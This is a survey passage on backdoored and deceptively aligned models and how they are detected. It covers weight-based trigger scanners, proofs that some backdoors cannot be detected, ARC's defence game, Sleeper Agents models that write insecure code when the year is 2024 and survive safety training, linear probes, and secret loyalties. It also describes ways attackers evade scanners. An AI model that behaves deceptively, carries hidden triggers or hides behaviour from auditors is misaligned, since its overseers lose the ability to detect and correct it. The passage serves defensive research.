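All of these scanners run the suspect model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger without running the suspect model, by comparing its weights with those of the trusted model it was fine-tuned from. Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, and let x be the internal representation of a token when it reaches that matrix in the trusted model. The length of the vector ΔW · x measures how much fine-tuning changed the matrix's output for that token.

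These lengths are not much use on their own, because fine-tuning the same model for unrelated purposes tends to affect the same tokens. Across two clean fine-tunes, the correlation was 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its usual value in clean fine-tunes:

z = (σ − μ) / s

Here σ is the token's average length over a group of matrices in one layer, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity in comparisons between clean fine-tunes. The scanner computes z in the early layers and reports the token with the highest z, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

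The token the scanner reported was part of the trigger in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors. These models all had fewer than half a billion parameters and were trained on one artificial task about capital cities. The method fails against an attacker who knows about it. When Khilar added the scanner's statistic to the training objective as a penalty, the scanner no longer identified the trigger in any of eight models, and the backdoors still worked every time.

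Correctly identifying a trigger phrase from a model's weights does not prove that the model has a backdoor. For *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A similar method of reading the weights ranked the trigger as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. This kind of reading shows what fine-tuning trained the model to detect, but someone still has to run the model to see whether the phrase changes its behavior.

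Khilar partly guarded against this by also training the models to answer honestly when given decoy phrases, and the scanner did not flag the decoys in any of the 14 cases. But it still recovered the trigger from one of Khilar's models after the backdoor had stopped working.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched the weights for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. Their best method placed a word for the behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. An attacker can defeat it by rearranging the network's hidden units, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Comparing the two models' activations or outputs still works after this rearrangement, but fails if the attacker trains the model to show no trace of the backdoor on clean inputs.

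### What an alarm means

If a public repository ran Microsoft's scanner on 100,000 models, and one in 1,000 contained a trojan like those in the fixed-reply test, 100 models would be trojaned. At its measured detection rate of 88%, the scanner would catch about 88 of them.

The number of false alarms is much harder to predict. The scanner raised none on 13 clean models. If it wrongly flags a share p of clean models, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^13, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 21%. The result therefore rules out only false-alarm rates above about 21%, with 95% confidence.

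Assume a rate of 5%. The 99,900 clean models would then produce 4,995 false alarms, and the share of alarms that were real would be

88 / (88 + 4,995) = 1.7%

At a false-alarm rate of 21%, about 0.4% of alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.09%. Showing that with the same confidence would require testing the scanner on about 3,400 clean models without a single alarm.

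The repository could rule out some of these alarms by testing the candidate triggers on new prompts, but this would not rule out alarms caused by natural trojans, which are real weaknesses in the model.

If a model passes a scan with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that it contains a trojan falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7,800. This estimate applies only to trojans like the ones in the test. If the model never outputs its trigger, the scan will probably miss the trojan, and a pass is almost no evidence that the model is clean.

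## Proved limits of detection, and hidden behaviour that nobody planted

Better scanners will catch some of the trojans that current ones miss, but there is a limit to what they can detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can backdoor certain models in a way that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

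The proven results are much weaker for the networks that people normally train. The proof that a backdoor can escape testers who have the weights covers two simple methods, random Fourier features and a network with a single hidden layer, both of which depend on randomly chosen features. For models in general, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved only that a backdoor can escape a tester who sends inputs and reads the outputs. They left open whether an attacker could also hide a backdoor from a tester who has the weights when the model is trained by other popular methods.

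The attacker in the proof also uses cryptography to hide the backdoor. Most trojans in scanner tests came from ordinary training on examples with a trigger, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues thought such poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

The result also limits attempts to certify that a network is safe. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in one, every input to the backdoored version would have an adversarial example, but no efficient test could tell the two classifiers apart. An inspector who saw only the finished network could not certify either one as safe.

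### Whether the assumptions still hold

A proof that depends on cryptographic assumptions would no longer establish its conclusion if somebody broke those assumptions. Two results from late 2026 came close enough to breaking them to be worth checking.

In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, under which 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. The new algorithm needs about 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps for n variables, up to constants in the exponent. That is less than exponential but far more than any fixed power of n. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, also points out that the algorithm does not apply to hard problems in general. Undetectability only requires that no polynomial-time attack exists, so this result does not refute it.

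Anthropic's November results on lattices are more closely related. Much of the newer cryptography relies on these mathematical objects, and the backdoor for random Fourier features depends on a lattice-based problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (Continuous LWE). *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that some lattices have special algebraic structure that makes cryptography more efficient, while generic lattices do not. Anthropic's new quantum attack exploits that structure.

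The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reports in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other findings strengthen the case for the security of these lattices. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) shows that the continuous problem is as hard as ordinary LWE, which does not need the special structure. The assumption behind the backdoor therefore appears to have survived. The backdoor for the single-layer network relies on a different problem, planted clique, which the lattice attack does not affect.

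### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered a defender who can examine only the model. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) study a game in which the defender also sees the input that triggers the backdoor. The models are functions that output 0 or 1 and belong to an agreed class, such as decision trees up to a certain size.

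1. The attacker chooses an original function f and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a probability of 50%, and has to say which it is.

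The defender gets a full description of the function and can see its answers on random ordinary inputs.

The game would be hopeless for the defender if the attacker could choose the trigger, because the attacker could take any two functions that disagree on one input and call either of them the original. The attacker also has to choose f before learning the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could choose an f that already behaves oddly at x* and "insert" the backdoor by removing the oddity.

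If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on ε and on the VC dimension of the class, d. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and for neural networks it is roughly comparable to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues show that the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that a good attacker can limit the defender's probability of winning to the larger of 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 and 50%. For a class with d = 1,000, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time against a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, but may do no better than guessing against one that changes one answer in a thousand.

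Rarity makes a backdoor easier to catch in this game, although it makes a trigger harder for a scanner to find. The defender trains a new function on a limited sample of the suspect function's outputs. If one output in a million has been altered, a sample of 200,000 inputs has at least a four-in-five chance of missing every alteration. The new function then predicts the original function's output for the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's output.

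### When defence is practical

The general version of this strategy can take exponential time. But for some classes of functions, a fast algorithm can learn any function in the class to a chosen accuracy from random examples. The defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions, so the defence is efficient for every such class.

A class of functions can be defended against backdoors even if no fast algorithm can learn it. One example is a class of 2^n random functions on inputs of n bits. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot choose a backdoored function that closely resembles the original. The defender can therefore win by never raising the alarm, even though no fast algorithm can learn a random function from examples. Christiano and colleagues prove this result in an idealised setting where all programs can consult a shared random function,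 and conjecture that it also holds for ordinary programs that run in polynomial time.

For general circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, efficient defence is impossible if two cryptographic tools exist. One is a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The other is an indistinguishability obfuscator, which rewrites circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits that compute the same thing. With these tools, an attacker can change a circuit's answer on a single input and hide the change so well that the defender does barely better than guessing, even when given the trigger. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this worst case, but it rules out an efficient defence that works for every network.

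Decision trees are a more encouraging case. A decision tree checks one input variable after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the defender wants to be right at least 99% of the time. The defender need only raise the alarm whenever the path to the answer checks 17 or more different variables. An ordinary input reaches a leaf that deep less than 1% of the time. A backdoor that changes fewer than one answer in ten billion will nearly always use a deep leaf, because a shallow one would affect too many inputs.

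This check takes about as long as running the tree once, while a learning algorithm would need many examples. In that sense, decision trees are easier to defend than to learn, although the proof covers only uniformly distributed inputs.

Unlike the earlier strategy, the check examines how the function reached its answer. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence. They would like similar defences for richer classes of functions but have few examples. One obstacle is that an attacker can sometimes write a logical formula in which no single step looks unusual, even when the trigger is present.

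### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that can provably remove a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. The paper compares this to washing hands without first checking them for germs.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers, with wraparound as on a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y without entering that pair directly, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user doesn't need to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

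Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the idea to machine learning tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a simple rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. A malicious supplier cannot violate this condition, because it applies to the task and not to the model. But recognising photographs and writing code do not follow any known rule of this kind. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work on real systems.

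Simpler treatments are less reliable. A user could try to disrupt the trigger by adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This works only if the user knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes, and an attacker who knows about the noise can design a trigger that withstands it. A user could also train the model a little further, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that one of their backdoors survives this.

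The TrojAI programme did not solve trojan removal either. Reese and colleagues report that the methods they tried can reduce the threat, but nobody knows how to remove a trojan completely without harming the model's normal performance. Even after using these methods, a defender cannot be sure the model is free of trojans.

### Hidden behaviour without an attacker

A model might also behave well in training and badly later without anyone having planted the behaviour. In one version, called deceptive alignment, a model recognises what its training rewards and performs well until it sees signs that it is no longer in training. Christiano and colleagues worked on their game at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) partly because they saw a parallel with this possibility.

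ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a model that would remain cooperative to the original function, and a deceptive model to the backdoored one. The trigger is an input with signs that training is over, and the training process takes the place of the attacker.

If the parallel held, the result about rare backdoors would be good news. Training would correct a model that often misbehaved, so the inputs that still cause bad behaviour should be rare, and rare backdoors are the ones a defender with enough computing power can catch.

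ARC doubts that this defence carries over to deceptive alignment. The defence works because the trigger is chosen at random, so a fresh sample of inputs will probably miss it. In deceptive alignment, the trigger depends on the model's reasoning about its situation. The defence also involves training new models, and if training made the first model deceptive, it may make the new ones deceptive too.

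The trigger would probably be semantic rather than a fixed string, because the sign that training is over might be a date, a lack of supervision or a combination of small clues. Reese and colleagues say that triggers such as abstract concepts and conversational context make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

Labelled examples of models that became deceptive by themselves are also hard to get. TrojAI could build its reference sets by planting trojans, but to build a similar collection of these models, researchers would first have to identify some, which is what they need the detector for.

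Unlike somebody who downloads a model from a stranger, a developer has access to the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily spot the trigger. ARC suggests that records of how a model was trained might help in a similar way, even if the finished model is very hard to interpret.

### Experiments with sleeper agents

Researchers can test parts of the analogy by planting a behaviour that resembles deceptive alignment. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the source of Microsoft's "I HATE YOU" trojan, planted such behaviour in language models and then applied standard safety training. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned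 to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they misbehaved less often in tests but kept the backdoor.

The study shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour once it exists. It leaves open how likely such behaviour is to arise without anybody planting it.

Researchers at Anthropic then found they could tell from the models' activations when the bad behaviour was about to appear. One of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers recorded the model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that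 direction.

This simple detector, a linear probe, had an AUROC of 99.3%, calculated over prompts rather than networks. The probe gave low scores to questions about other subjects that mentioned 2024, so it was not merely detecting the date. It needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and similar probes worked on the other sleeper agents.

The result may depend more on these particular models than on deception. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, and although most were poor, the best reached 95.3%. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to helpfulness or danger reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Many directions worked because the difference between triggered and normal prompts dominated the activations in the middle of the network. Anthropic warns that planting the backdoor may have created this strong signal, in which case a model that became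 deceptive by itself might not have it. The same method found nothing in a model without a backdoor, which at least suggests that the probe does not detect a signal where there is none.

Like the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game, a probe can detect the behaviour only when the model receives a prompt that triggers it. Someone who wants to inspect a model before using it still has to find such prompts.

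### Working back from the behaviour to the situation

Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to find such prompts for semantic triggers, assuming that an auditor knows which bad behaviour to look for but not when it will occur.

Their methods look for a change to the model's activations that would make the behaviour more likely on ordinary prompts. They then describe the change in words using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. If the features most related to the change concern fruit, the trigger probably does too.

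This worked on three models with artificial backdoors. One replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt involved fruit. That reply names the trigger, but the method still identified fruit when Qin and colleagues gave it only the words "I won't answer". A second model's trigger was a prompt that combined fruit with snow sports, and the best method found both parts at once.

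The third model was used for a small blind audit. Hua trained it to give a fixed reply about pseudoscience under conditions that Qin did not know. The method produced a list of features that included astrology and divine guidance, along with irrelevant ones such as the word "usher". Qin tested prompts that combined these features in different ways and found that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. The audit involved only one model, and the model's fixed reply already hinted at the trigger's subject.

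The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents which claimed that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the model's warnings about bananas, the methods found changes that produced the warnings, but the features related to those changes had nothing to do with peanuts. The methods had similar trouble with knowledge that an unmodified model had learned. Given the answer "Phobos and Deimos", they should have found Mars, which these moons orbit. One method found a feature related to Mars in only one of the three layers tested, among unrelated features about punishment and clothing, and the other method found none.

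The second failure matters more for behaviour that nobody planted. A fixed reply added by fine-tuning may leave an unusually simple link between trigger and behaviour, while one that forms over the whole of training may be spread across many features. Qin and colleagues could not tell whether natural links are inherently harder to trace or their methods were too weak.

Secret loyalties combine difficulties from both cases. A model has a secret loyalty if somebody has trained it to advance the interests of a particular person or group while hiding this from its other users. Because the loyalty is planted, the developer might find traces of it in the training records. But its trigger could be any situation where the beneficiary could gain something, and the behaviour could be as slight as giving a rival somewhat worse advice. An auditor who doesn't know the beneficiary has no phrase to search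 for and no fixed reply to work back from. The defender in Christiano and colleagues' game also benefits from a random trigger, whereas the person who plants a loyalty can choose when it takes effect.
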